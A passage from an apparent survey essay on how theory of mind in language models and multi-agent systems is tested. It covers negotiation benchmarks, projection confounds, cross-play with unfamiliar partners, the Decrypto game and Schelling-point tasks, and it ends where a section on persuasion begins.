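New situations can also make a model fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Several models passed a test about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", but when the bag was transparent, they still predicted that someone looking at it would believe the label. A model that didn't connect transparency with seeing inside would make the same mistake. People also do worse on such altered items, though not as badly as the models. Hu and colleagues therefore ask testers to state what other skills a test requires and to add control conditions for them. The household tasks in EnactToM had the same problem, since a team could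 fail them through poor planning.

### Knowing when to think about minds

The wording of a test question can also cue the kind of reasoning a model should use. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides theory of mind into two steps. An agent first decides whether it needs to think about someone's mind, and how deeply (such as what Sally believes, or what Anne believes that Sally believes). It then works out what the belief is. So an agent can go wrong by considering minds when there is no need, by failing to consider them when there is, or by reasoning badly at the right depth. "Where does Sally think the marble is?" mostly tests the second step, because the wording already makes it clear that Sally's thoughts matter.

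To support this, Wagner and colleagues took 100 items from each of two benchmarks, HiToM and FANToM, and asked models only how many levels of belief each question involved. GPT-4o was right on 92% of the HiToM questions and 86% of the FANToM questions, rising to 100% and 92% when it reasoned step by step. The HiToM paper had reported that GPT-4 answered only 59% of the benchmark's questions correctly. The models did equally well at identifying the level without seeing the stories, so the wording of the questions must reveal it. This is good evidence that the benchmarks skip the first step, but weak evidence about whether GPT-4o knows when to consider other minds, because counting the nested beliefs in a question is a different skill.

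An interactive test can leave the agent to decide when and how deeply to reason about its partner's mind. In a negotiation, for example, no one prompts it to consider what the other side wants. The right depth depends on the partner. With a cooperative partner, an agent may need little more than shared norms, and reasoning too deeply can make it suspect harm where there is none. It needs to reason more deeply about a competitor who might bluff. But the outcome of the interaction won't show which step went wrong.

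### Predicting actions and explaining them

Someone with a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions should be able to use it both to predict actions and to explain them. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. An advantage of their approach is that a model could pass the main tests with a theory quite unlike a human one, as long as it applied the theory consistently.

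In their first task, a character stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character likes at least one of the fruits and has beliefs about the contents, which may be false. GPT-4o had to predict which container the character would open. The 243 cases cover every combination of 9 possible contents, 9 beliefs and 3 desires. Crossing the room makes sense only if the character believes that the box holds nothing but a fruit it dislikes. GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a set of rules that took account of beliefs, desires and effort than with simpler rules that left some of these out, including one that always predicted the box.

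The researchers then turned the same 243 cases into choices at a film festival. A film starting in 5 minutes replaced the box, a film starting in 90 minutes replaced the basket, and action and romance replaced the fruit. If GPT-4o had been applying one abstract theory, its predictions should have been nearly the same in both settings, but the correlation was only 0.48. When it had to infer mental states from actions, its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly well across the settings (0.78), but its inferences about desires were almost uncorrelated (0.18).

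Muchovej and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o would predict an action from the mental states it had inferred from that action. It didn't do so reliably in either setting. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, and that it lacks theory of mind despite doing well on individual tasks.

The mismatch between the settings is weaker evidence than it looks. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger burden than walking 50 steps, so a good predictor might reasonably be more confident in one setting than the other. This doesn't explain the inconsistency within each setting, but the researchers compared that inconsistency with near-perfect consistency, which people may not reach either. They also tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so the results provide little evidence about models from late 2026. Testers could still use the method on newer models. They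 could also use it in interactive tests, by asking an agent both to predict a partner's move from the partner's aims and to infer those aims from the move.

### Forty negotiations with an answer key

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, gave both partners in an interactive test a hidden state. They generated 40 negotiations about job offers and supply contracts. Each covers five issues, with five possible settings per issue. Each side has a private table that divides 100 points among the issues:

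- Two issues matter more to one side than to the other, so both sides can gain by trading them.
- One issue matters equally to both, and they want opposite things.
- One issue is compatible, meaning that both sides want the same setting and only have to notice.
- One issue matters little to either side.

Each side also has a reservation value, the least it should accept, which is 30% of its maximum.

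There are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible deals, so a computer can work out what each is worth to both sides. A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the values to the two sides, then deal $x$ is Pareto optimal when there is no deal $y$ with

$$U_1(y) \ge U_1(x), \qquad U_2(y) \ge U_2(x),$$

and at least one of the two strictly greater. For example, if both sides want an early start date and they agree on a late one, the deal isn't Pareto optimal, because an earlier date would help both.

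Models from two families, which Li and colleagues don't name, played each other in 40 negotiations. They played each one from both sides, and under both an instruction to be honest about their priorities and permission to mislead, for a total of 160 pairs. The agents reached a deal in 154 of them (96.2%), after about six turns on average. Only one deal (0.7%) was Pareto optimal. The average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available, and 76.6% of deals missed the best setting on the compatible issue.

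Li and colleagues calculated how a deal picked at random from those both sides would accept would compare. It would be Pareto optimal 1.1% of the time and have the best setting on the compatible issue 24.8% of the time. The agents did no better on either measure, but they lost slightly less joint value than random deals, by 3.7 percentage points, so the negotiating achieved something. Pareto optimal deals are so rare here that this measure could hardly have revealed a modest skill. The compatible issue is stronger evidence, because an agent that understood its partner should have found it easy.

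### Similar partners make an agent look perceptive

Li and colleagues then froze the transcripts, which fixed what the partners had said and offered. They gave each transcript and a private table of points to a reader, which was also a language model. The reader had to report the partner's priorities, the compatible issues and the partner's reservation value. The researchers ran 2,880 of these probes, one for each combination of 160 transcripts, two sides and nine conditions. The conditions differed in one respect at a time, such as the reader's own preferences or the partner's tone.

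Changing a negotiator's preferences after the fact would make its earlier moves look odd. For this comparison, the researchers therefore presented the reader as an outside analyst with a stake of its own in such deals. These are the results for the eight conditions that asked what the partner wanted:

| Condition | Reader named the partner's top priority |
|---|---|
| Reader presented as the negotiator | 51.2% |
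| Reader presented as an outside analyst | 53.8% |
| Analyst with the same preferences as the partner | 66.6% |
| Analyst with opposed preferences | 51.6% |
| Partner's messages reworded to sound assertive | 52.5% |
| Partner's messages reworded to sound accommodating | 47.2% |
| Partner described as senior | 52.8% |
| Partner described as junior | 52.8% |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the reader did learn something from the transcripts. But given the same evidence, it was 15 percentage points more accurate when it happened to share the partner's preferences. Li and colleagues attribute this to projection, in which the reader fills gaps in its knowledge of the partner with its own preferences. Tone had a smaller effect. Seniority had none on this measure, although the reader estimated a slightly higher reservation value for senior partners.

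A simple model shows how projection inflates scores. Suppose that the reader names its own top priority with probability $q$, and otherwise makes a real inference that is right with probability $p$. Its accuracy is then

$$\text{same preferences: } q + (1-q)\,p \qquad\qquad \text{opposed preferences: } (1-q)\,p$$

The difference between the two is $q$, so the results above give $q = 0.15$ and $p \approx 0.61$. The reader scores 15 points higher when its partner is similar, even though its inferences are equally good in both cases. An agent that only projected would score 100% with a partner who shared its preferences and 0% with one who had a different top priority. An agent that never considers its partner could therefore score highly on a test in which partners usually want the same things. Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for partners with aligned and opposed preferences.

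Projection can be reasonable. In a group whose members mostly want the same things, an agent's own preferences are evidence about everyone else's. The score would still be inflated, because the tester wants to know what the agent learned from its specific partner.

The ninth condition asked what the partner believed the reader's own top priority was. In 72.5% of cases, the answer matched the belief the partner had reported, although that belief was correct in only 51.2% of cases. Li and colleagues conclude that agents follow the conversation much better than they follow what the partner thinks and wants. However, a single model answered all 2,880 probes, so the prediction and the belief it was supposed to predict came from the same model reading the same transcript. The two could therefore match even if the model was not modelling the partner. Self-play has the same problem, but here it arises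 in the measurement instead of the negotiation.

Li and colleagues list the single reader among their limitations, and add that their scenarios are synthetic and more regular than real negotiations.

### Does a stated belief show what guided the move?

Using a single reader is also a problem because each negotiation was between models from two different families, so for at least half of the negotiators, the stated beliefs came from a model that hadn't made the moves. The first two rows of the table therefore compare two ways of addressing a reader, not taking part in a negotiation with watching one. Li and colleagues note that even when a model reports its own beliefs, the report may differ from whatever guided its moves. In their data, the half of the pairs with more accurate reports got only slightly better deals, losing 20.0% of the joint value compared with 21.3% for the rest.

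An agent can also hold an accurate belief and use it poorly, as Llama 2 did in rock-paper-scissors. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. Another model extracted the agents' beliefs about their partners from their written reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, about 70% of the beliefs of buyers who had the list were correct.

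But when only the seller had such a list, the buyer gained. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal deal, the buyer's average result rose by 0.069. The seller's fell by 0.044, which could be chance. Sellers tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted without getting much in return. A bad deal therefore doesn't prove that the agent had no model of its partner. The informed agents' accurate beliefs are less impressive because the agents could copy them from the list, though the uninformed agents also did better than chance.

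A stronger test is to change what the agent knows about its partner and see whether its results change. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this in negotiations over a single price. A program with a secret reservation price, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance made the partner's decisions, and a language model only put them into words. Of the thirteen models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, all but GPT-4o-mini reached agreement in more than 93% of the negotiations where a deal was possible, but they captured from 52% to 69% of the available gain. Grok 4.20 reported the most accurate beliefs about the partner but ranked only ninth by gain.

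The researchers then ran negotiations with different amounts of help. In one version, the agent received the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the partner's hidden state, given the evidence so far. In another, it was simply given the hidden state. If $U^*$ is the average result of the best policy they could compute, the agent's shortfall splits into three parts:

$$U^* - U_{\text{alone}} = \underbrace{(U_{\text{probabilities}} - U_{\text{alone}})}_{\text{inference}} + \underbrace{(U_{\text{revealed}} - U_{\text{probabilities}})}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{(U^* - U_{\text{revealed}})}_{\text{action}}$$

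GPT-4o-mini still had 98% of its shortfall when it knew the partner's hidden state, so its main problem was acting on the information. Claude Opus 4.7's shortfall disappeared when it knew the hidden state, but shrank by only 1% when it was given the exact probabilities. Either its own inferences were already about as useful as perfect ones, or it couldn't use a list of probabilities. The stronger models' reported beliefs didn't become more accurate over ten rounds, which favours the second explanation, but only if the models acted on those beliefs.

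Models seem to differ in how closely their actions follow their stated beliefs. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compared the two at each decision in games with hidden information. Where a model's actions responded to the state of the game, they fitted its stated beliefs better than chance for a Qwen model (by 0.19) and a Mistral model (by 0.17), but OLMo's fit was 0.04 below chance. Testers therefore can't assume that a model's answers about its partner explain its moves unless they have checked that model.

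### Forecasting how a real person will respond

A researcher can look up the hidden state of a program or an agent with assigned preferences, but not that of a person. A person given a table of points may also care about fairness or going home early. The researcher can always check a forecast of what the person will do.

Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, looked for studies that had done this. They use "social world model" for the part of a system that forecasts how someone will respond to a possible move. A direct test of such a forecast has to meet three conditions in the same experiment:

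1. The system or the experimenter chooses the move.
2. A real person responds to it.
3. The researchers compare the response with a forecast that used only information available when the move was chosen.

Jiang and Wang classified 113 works from 1999 to 2026 by their primary evaluation, the one emphasised in the abstract and main results. Of the 106 with an evaluation they could classify, 40 measured success at a task, 32 predicted what followed actions in recorded data, and 25 tested inferences about someone's current state. Only nine measured a real person's response to an assigned move, and only two of those also compared an eligible forecast with the response. In one, Mandel and colleagues (2014) chose tutoring actions at random and predicted how learners would respond. In the other, Soh and colleagues (2020) showed people a robot succeeding or failing at some tasks and predicted how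 much they would trust it with other tasks. Neither involved a language model. Jiang and Wang also checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found none that met all three conditions.

The first condition matters because people choose their moves for reasons. For example, suppose a record covers 200 negotiations. In half of them, the partner is keen and accepts 80% of the time, whatever the negotiator does. In the other half, the partner is reluctant and accepts 20% of the time. Negotiators can often sense which kind of partner they have, and they concede to 90 of the keen partners but only 10 of the reluctant ones. In this record, partners accept after 74% of concessions and after only 26% of other moves. A model trained on it could predict new negotiations of the same kind quite well, and its predictions would make concessions look effective. But if a researcher flipped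 a coin to decide when to concede, partners would accept 50% of the time whether or not the negotiator conceded.

Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $a$ the next move and $Y$ the response. Recorded conversations give $P(Y \mid h, a)$, the probability of a response after a move that someone chose to make. An agent choosing its next move needs $P(Y \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a))$, the probability of the response if it makes that move regardless of what would normally lead to it. The two are equal if $h$ contains everything relevant that influenced the choice, but a transcript omits influences such as facial expressions.

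Jiang and Wang propose an experiment that would test forecasts properly. A system negotiates with a person until a turn chosen by a rule fixed in advance. It can then send one of two messages, either conceding an item or repeating the offer with a justification. Before anyone knows which message will be sent, the system records the probability that the person will accept after each. A coin flip then selects the message, and the researchers record whether the person accepts in the next turn. They score each forecast by its squared error, $(\hat p - Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the person accepts and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0.8 has an error of 0.04 if the person accepts and 0.64 if not.

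The model has to beat two baselines. One uses the conversation but not the message, so a model can't beat it just by identifying people who are about to agree. The other uses only each message's average acceptance rate, so a model can't beat it just by learning that concessions are popular. The researchers train all three forecasters on one group of people and test them on another.

However, a model could beat both baselines by combining a good estimate of how agreeable the person is with the average effect of each message. It still could not predict which people respond better to a justification than to a concession, which an agent must do to suit its move to its partner. Testing for this ability would require a third baseline that simply combines the two estimates.

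Jiang and Wang acknowledge limits to their audit. One author classified all the works, starting from language models' suggestions and knowing the study's hypothesis. The other independently checked only the decisive cases. They widened the written inclusion rule after collecting the works, though this didn't add or remove any. They found both direct tests only in a later search for such tests, so there may be others. The counts therefore describe these 113 works and don't show how common direct tests are in the field.

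They also point out that their experiment covers only the next response, and that nobody can observe how the same person would have responded to the other message. Better forecasts also do not guarantee better decisions. In the tutoring study, the model's predictions of how learners would respond improved, but the teaching policy selected with the model earned less reward.

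## The view that an agent must be tested with many unfamiliar partners

When Li and colleagues had a language model read negotiations, it judged the partner's priorities better if it shared them. Two copies of one agent share much more than priorities, including habits, a sense of what is obvious and, if they trained together, conventions that nobody else knows. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, who train several agents at once by trial and error, ran into this problem well before language models played such games. They hold that a high score is weak evidence of social skill unless the agent earned it with partners it had never met.

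### Private codes

Suppose two players each choose one of ten numbered doors, and both score a point if they choose the same one. Agents that train together will soon settle on a door, say number 7, and then score every time. Another pair, trained separately, might settle on number 3 and also score every time. But a player from one pair would never score with a player from the other.

To measure this, a researcher runs the same training method $n$ times from different random starting points, which gives the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$. The researcher then compares how well each policy does with itself and with the others:

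$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} S(\pi_i, \pi_i) \qquad\qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} S(\pi_i, \pi_j)$$

The first number is the average self-play score and the second is the average cross-play score. If each training run settles on a door at random, self-play is 1 and cross-play is about 0.1. A large gap between the two scores suggests the agents rely on conventions that arose by chance.

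Real games have less obvious conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that hint "blue" to make a partner play the first card from the left. The hint then has nothing to do with colour. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that each agent understood very well what the other knew.

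### Working with strangers

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged the field to build an agent that could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination, a problem now called ad hoc teamwork. They compared it to strangers in a park helping an injured cyclist. Nobody knows who has first-aid training or a phone, and some don't share a language, but they have to divide up the work quickly.

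Their test compares two agents as substitutes. The researcher draws a task, draws a team from a pool of potential teammates that can do the task well enough, and removes one member at random. Each agent takes the empty place in turn. After many repetitions, the agent with the higher total is the better teammate. Because only one member changes, the test avoids the problem with the apparent self-play in EnactToM.

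Zero-shot coordination is a narrower problem. Separate groups of researchers agree on a training method, train their agents without any contact, and then put them together. A good method produces agents that score well in cross-play. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hengyuan Hu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. In the door game, it would shuffle the numbers separately for each player during training, so that one player's door 7 might be the other's door 3, and no habit about numbers would help them coordinate. But if one door were red and the other nine white, shuffling the numbers would leave the colours unchanged, and agents from separate training runs would all learn to choose the red door. The researcher has to specify which labels are interchangeable.

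Other-Play agents still had trouble with some unfamiliar partners. In three-player Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that they scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 with agents from other training runs, and 12.18 in teams with Clone Bot, a program trained to imitate human players. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) report in *The Yōkai Learning Environment* that the best methods now achieve nearly perfect cross-play in Hanabi between training runs. They offer a new game because Hanabi leaves little room to measure further progress.

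Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind released in 2021, extended testing with unfamiliar partners beyond cooperation. DeepMind trained populations of agents for many games, some cooperative and some competitive, and the tested agents never met these populations in training. An agent that had learned to deal only with its training partners would do poorly in the tests.

### Decrypto

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, applied this approach to language models with a word game. Alice and Bob are a team, and Eve plays against them. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords in a fixed order, for example star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn has four steps:

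1. Alice receives a random code of three different digits from 1 to 4, such as 2-3-4, which stands for jazz, thunder and plane.
2. Alice gives one public hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff".
3. Bob, who knows the keywords, and Eve, who doesn't, guess the code separately.
4. All three see the code and both guesses.

Eve wins after two miscommunications (wrong guesses by Bob) or two interceptions (correct guesses by Eve). Alice and Bob win if they survive eight turns. The game gets harder for Alice and Bob over time because Eve can look back at old hints. If the hints for the third keyword have been "lightning" and "Zeus", Eve can connect "storm" with the digit 3 without working out that the keyword is "thunder".

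Alice therefore has two listeners with different knowledge. A hint that is too obscure loses Bob, and one that is too obvious helps Eve. Lupu and colleagues express the value of giving hints $u$ for code $m$ as

$$U(u,m) = \beta \log P_{\text{literal}}(m \mid u) + \varepsilon \log\big(1 - P_{\text{Eve}}(m \mid u)\big)$$

Here $P_{\text{literal}}$ is the probability that someone who knows the keywords and takes the hints literally would choose the code, and $P_{\text{Eve}}$ is the probability that Eve would. The weight $\beta$ reflects how much a miscommunication would matter on this turn, and $\varepsilon$ reflects how much an interception would. On the eighth turn, for example, a first interception can no longer lose the game, so $\varepsilon$ is zero.

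Bob can use the same reasoning in reverse. Suppose the hints fit two codes equally well, and Eve would guess the first with 80% probability and the second with 20%. If the first code were the real one, Alice would probably have looked for safer hints. In the simplest version of the model, Bob should assign 80% probability to the second code if Alice had equally good alternatives for both. To get this right, Bob has to consider what Alice expects Eve to think.

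### Word lists that match

This describes ideal play, but two of the players that Lupu and colleagues built do well without any of it. Each uses a word embedding (GloVe in one, Word2Vec in the other), which represents every word as a list of numbers so that a program can calculate how similar two words are. As Alice, the player picks each hint at random from the $K$ words most similar to the keyword, leaving out any that are closer to another keyword. As Bob, it matches each hint to the most similar keyword.

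If Alice and Bob use the same embedding, Bob decodes every hint correctly, however large $K$ is. A larger $K$ makes the hints more obscure and harder for Eve to intercept, so the researchers could make the team almost as strong as they liked in self-play by increasing it. But when one player used GloVe and the other Word2Vec, most games ended in miscommunication once $K$ exceeded 128. "Oil", for instance, is the 50th most similar hint word to "fire" in GloVe, but isn't in the top 1,000 in Word2Vec.

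Two players with the same embedding don't need any theory of mind, although Lupu and colleagues describe them as sharing perfect theory of mind. Alice never considers what Bob knows, and the hints work because Bob consults the same list. This is the clearest case of a partner confound from similarity, since replacing Bob's list ruins the score even though Alice plays exactly as before.

The comparisons with language models use $K = 16$, which keeps the hints close enough to the keywords that hints chosen with one embedding can be interpreted with the other.

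### Language models with each other

When Lupu and colleagues compared different pairs of teammates, they always had Llama 3.1-70B play Eve, so a longer game could not be due to a weaker opponent. They also checked that their results for the word-embedding players held with other Eves.

Teams of one language model and one word-embedding player miscommunicated much more than teams of two language models or two word-embedding players. But among the language models, there was no gap between self-play and cross-play. The number of miscommunications depended mainly on which model played Bob, and was highest with the small Llama 3.1-8B in that role.

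This fits poorly with the idea that copies succeed through a private code. Nobody had trained these models together on Decrypto, so they had no opportunity to develop one. Copies could also misunderstand each other. In one game, Llama 3.1-8B gave the hint "biology" for the keyword "cell", and another copy took it to mean "mother". But language models learn from much of the same text, and cross-play between two of them can't remove an advantage that comes from this shared background. To remove it, a tester needs a partner with a different background, such as a person.

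The researchers also checked whether the wording of the prompts explained the models' poor play. They wrote five system prompts and five turn-by-turn prompts for each of Alice and Bob, for a total of $5^4 = 625$ combinations, and ran all of them with Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.1-70B. Model size affected game length more than the wording did. This makes wording a less likely explanation for those two models' poor play, but the researchers didn't run the same check on the newer reasoning models.

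Lupu and colleagues dropped the win rate as their main measure because Eve won almost every game between language models, which were much better at intercepting hints than at giving them. The win rate doesn't distinguish a loss on turn 3 from a loss on turn 7. They instead counted miscommunications and interceptions separately and reported the average number of turns. Human teams won four games out of ten against the same Eve, so the imbalance wasn't inherent in the game.

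### Language models with people's hints

Lupu and colleagues also used those ten human games to test models with unfamiliar partners. They kept the human Alice's hints and Eve's original guesses, and replaced the human Bob with various models. A game ends after two miscommunications, so a team can have at most 20 in ten games.

| Player in Bob's place | Miscommunications in ten games | Average turns per game |
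|---|---|---|
| Human (original games) | 11 | 6.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 12.7 | 6.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 5.53 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 5.23 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 18.7 | 4.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 19.7 | 4.43 |
| GloVe | 20.0 | 3.10 |
| Word2Vec | 20.0 | 2.70 |

The word-embedding players, which had outperformed every language model when they played with each other, came near the bottom. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had been the strongest language model when its partners and opponents were other language models, but with human hints it did clearly worse than GPT-4o. A tester who used only AI partners would have recommended the wrong one of these two models for working with people. This reversal is the study's best argument for testing with several kinds of partner.

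The comparison with the human Bobs is less fair. Each human Alice could see her teammate's guesses and choose later hints accordingly. A model that took Bob's place received hints meant for someone else and could not influence them, so these replays are static tests by the definition used here. They show that most of the models were bad at decoding people's hints, but a live partner might have noticed the wrong guesses and given easier hints.

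Ten games are also very few. Lupu and colleagues reran each model three times, which measures how much each model varies but not how much people do, and they don't claim that their players represent people in general.

One model was a version of Llama 3.1-8B with extra training on theory-of-mind stories. It did no better than the ordinary version as Bob or as Eve, and did slightly worse on average. Practice with static tests evidently didn't carry over to this game.

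### Smarties and mountains

Lupu and colleagues then adapted two classic experiments with children. In the Smarties task, a child sees a Smarties box, expects sweets and discovers that it holds pencils. The experimenter asks what the child first thought was inside, and what another child would think. Young children often answer "pencils" to both questions.

In the Decrypto version, the game so far replaces the closed box, and the secret keywords replace the pencils. Eve gets three separate prompts. In prompt A, she guesses the four keywords. In prompt B, she is shown the keywords and has to say what she thought they were before. In prompt C, she is also shown the keywords, but has to say what a second interceptor would have thought they were. The researchers used only turns on which her guess in A was wrong.

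An answer to B or C passes weak scoring if it differs from the real keywords, and passes strong scoring only if it matches the answer to A. Most models did well under weak scoring, where Llama 3.1-70B scored slightly higher than newer models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. No model exceeded 10% under strong scoring.

Weak scoring is lenient, since four random words would pass. Strong scoring is severe because the prompts are independent. A model answering B can't see its answer to A, so it has to reconstruct a four-word guess it never made in that conversation. A child in the Smarties task, by contrast, has just looked at the box and only has to remember.

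For prompt C, strong scoring also assumes that the second interceptor would think exactly what Eve thought, which is justified only if the two are copies. A model that recognised that another player might make a different wrong guess would fail, so this part of the test rewards models for assuming that other minds are like their own.

The other experiment is based on one by the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which a child looks at a model of three mountains and has to say what someone sitting elsewhere would see. In Decrypto, Alice gives the hints and then predicts Eve's guess. All the models tested except Llama 3.1-70B predicted on nearly every turn that Eve would guess the correct code, but Eve did so only about 52% of the time. Lupu and colleagues argue that the models failed to account for Eve not knowing the keywords, and that they didn't choose better hints even though they predicted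 that Eve would guess the code.

The ICML 2026 version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* still concludes that reasoning models do significantly worse on these tasks than older models, and likens the gaps to those in children under five. The reasoning models with published results, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the comparison doesn't show whether the trend has continued to late 2026.

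### Is it Alice's skill or Eve's predictability?

An Alice who always predicts that Eve will guess the correct code is right whenever Eve intercepts, which here is about 52% of the time. If a weaker Eve intercepted only 10% of the time, the same rule would be right only 10% of the time. Prediction accuracy therefore depends partly on how good Eve is and how predictable her guesses are. This probably explains why Llama 3.1-70B had the lowest prediction accuracy even though it was the model that remembered what Eve didn't know.

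The gap between nearly 100% and 52% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers asked for a single prediction rather than probabilities. Suppose Eve has a 60% chance of finding the code on each of ten turns. The best single prediction each time is that she will find it, so an Alice who understood Eve perfectly would predict ten interceptions when only about six would happen.

The first turn is more revealing because Eve has no earlier hints and can only guess among 24 codes. In one example, the keywords were hill, library, material and marriage, and the hints were "slope", "ceremony" and "fabric". Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the keywords among the things Eve knew. In a similar example, o1 predicted that Eve would guess the correct code, even though the prompt had stated that she didn't know the keywords. Llama 3.1-70B concluded, after some rambling, that the guess would be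 random. These explanations are more direct evidence of a failure to take Eve's perspective than the percentages, though the published examples all come from the first turn of the same game. Lupu and colleagues suggest that training on problems with checkable answers may have taught reasoning models to always give a definite answer.

A tester could separate Alice's skill from Eve's predictability by asking Alice for probabilities instead of a single prediction. Running Eve many times on the same hints would also help. If Eve's most common guess appears in only 30% of the runs, no Alice can reliably predict Eve more than 30% of the time, so a score of 30% would be excellent.

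### Choosing the same word as a copy

A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is a choice that people converge on without communicating because each expects the other to find it obvious. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, a study from July 2026, tested whether language models can find one when the players know different things. Two players each receive a profession and the same four words, and they succeed if they choose the same word. For example, the first player is a tailor, the second is a surgeon, and the words are bicycle, scalpel, fabric and stitches. The expected answer depends on who knows what:

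- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's profession, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor should realise this.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

Each player also learns from the prompt what the other knows. Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect in the first two conditions, but struggled in the third unless the prompt included an instruction to think about the other player's knowledge. When just one player knew the other's profession, most models reached the expected answer in only 20% to 30% of games. A surgeon who always chose "scalpel" and a tailor who chose at random would succeed 25% of the time. Each combination of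 model, condition and prompt had only ten games, so small differences between models mean little.

Every pair consisted of two copies of the same model, as Rocca and colleagues acknowledge. Predicting a copy requires no knowledge of other minds in general, because the tailor only has to work out what it would choose if it were the surgeon. This gives the right answer even if the model's associations are peculiar. If one model associates "fabric" with a surgeon and another doesn't, each may do well with a copy of itself and badly with the other.

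The design limits this advantage. The professions pull the copies towards different words, so two copies that both follow their first association will usually fail. The researchers also counted matches on unexpected words separately from matches on the expected word. But a shared default can also lead to the expected word. "Bicycle" comes first in alphabetical order, so two copies that habitually choose the alphabetically first word would get full marks in the third condition of this example.

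Gemini 3.1 Pro also had an advantage over the other models. Rocca and colleagues used it to write the scenarios, so it determined which word suited both professions, and they later used it to grade the models' reasoning. Its high score may partly reflect agreement with its own word associations. Having people check the word lists would test for this. Rocca and colleagues plan stricter checks of how well the words fit the professions. They also propose pairing different models, which would test for shared defaults, and trying the game with human players.

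### Who chooses the strangers?

Even when an agent is tested with many unfamiliar partners, the result can depend on how the tester chooses them. Suppose that two cars meet on a narrow road and each driver has to move to one side. A share $w$ of drivers always moves left and the rest always move right. An agent that always moves left succeeds with probability $w$, and one that always moves right succeeds with probability $1-w$. Which agent is the better partner depends entirely on $w$, and averaging over more drivers doesn't help if the tester has no reason to prefer one value of $w$.

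Stone and colleagues' procedure shows only that one agent is a better teammate than another for a stated set of tasks and a stated pool of teammates. Each teammate must belong to at least one team in the pool that does well enough, which excludes partners that nobody could work with. But two pairs of agents that have settled on different doors would both qualify. A person with excellent theory of mind would also fail to guess a stranger's door in a single round, so a low cross-play score doesn't always indicate poor social skill. For the score to reflect that skill, the partner has to give some clue to its habits, and the agent needs time to use it.

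Researchers who work on zero-shot coordination use the training method to generate the pool of partners instead of picking them by hand. But one team usually writes a single version of the training program and runs it several times, whereas separate groups would write different programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (August 2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters for Other-Play in the game Yōkai. They made 22 versions of the program, which differed in details such as the type of neural network and the number of layers, and trained each one eight times. They then discarded the 11 versions that played poorly even with themselves. Among the rest, the average cross-play score was 4.89 between agents from the same version and 4.85 between agents from different versions.

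This is good evidence that the usual shortcut is reasonable for that method and game. But one team produced all the versions, so they may differ less than versions by people who had interpreted the method independently. The study also covers only partners that have agreed on a training method, which is impossible with a human stranger. The low scores of Other-Play agents with Clone Bot suggest that the lack of such an agreement can matter a lot.

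In Melting Pot, the people who train an agent do not choose its test partners, which makes it harder to tailor the agent to the test. Melting Pot's designers still had to choose the held-out populations. For an agent that will work with people, the most relevant pool is a sample of those people. Such a sample is expensive to recruit and soon goes out of date if those people adapt to the agents they use.

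An agent can do well with unfamiliar partners either by working out each partner's habits or by not relying on habits at all. *Off-Belief Learning* trained a Hanabi agent to interpret hints without any conventions, and reports that it cooperated better with unfamiliar partners than Other-Play agents did. The agent didn't have to learn anything about a particular partner, so a high cross-play score alone would not show whether an agent had worked out its partners' habits.

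## Can an agent succeed without modelling its partner?

A Hanabi agent that avoids conventions can play well with strangers without working out anything about them. Persuading people this way seems harder, because what changes someone's mind depends on what they already know and care about. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can persuade people without working this out. The paper defines planning theory of mind as the ability to work out how changing someone's beliefs or desires would change their behaviour, and to act on it. An agent needs this ability to get Sally to look for her marble in the basket, but not to predict that she will look there.

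### Choosing what to leave out

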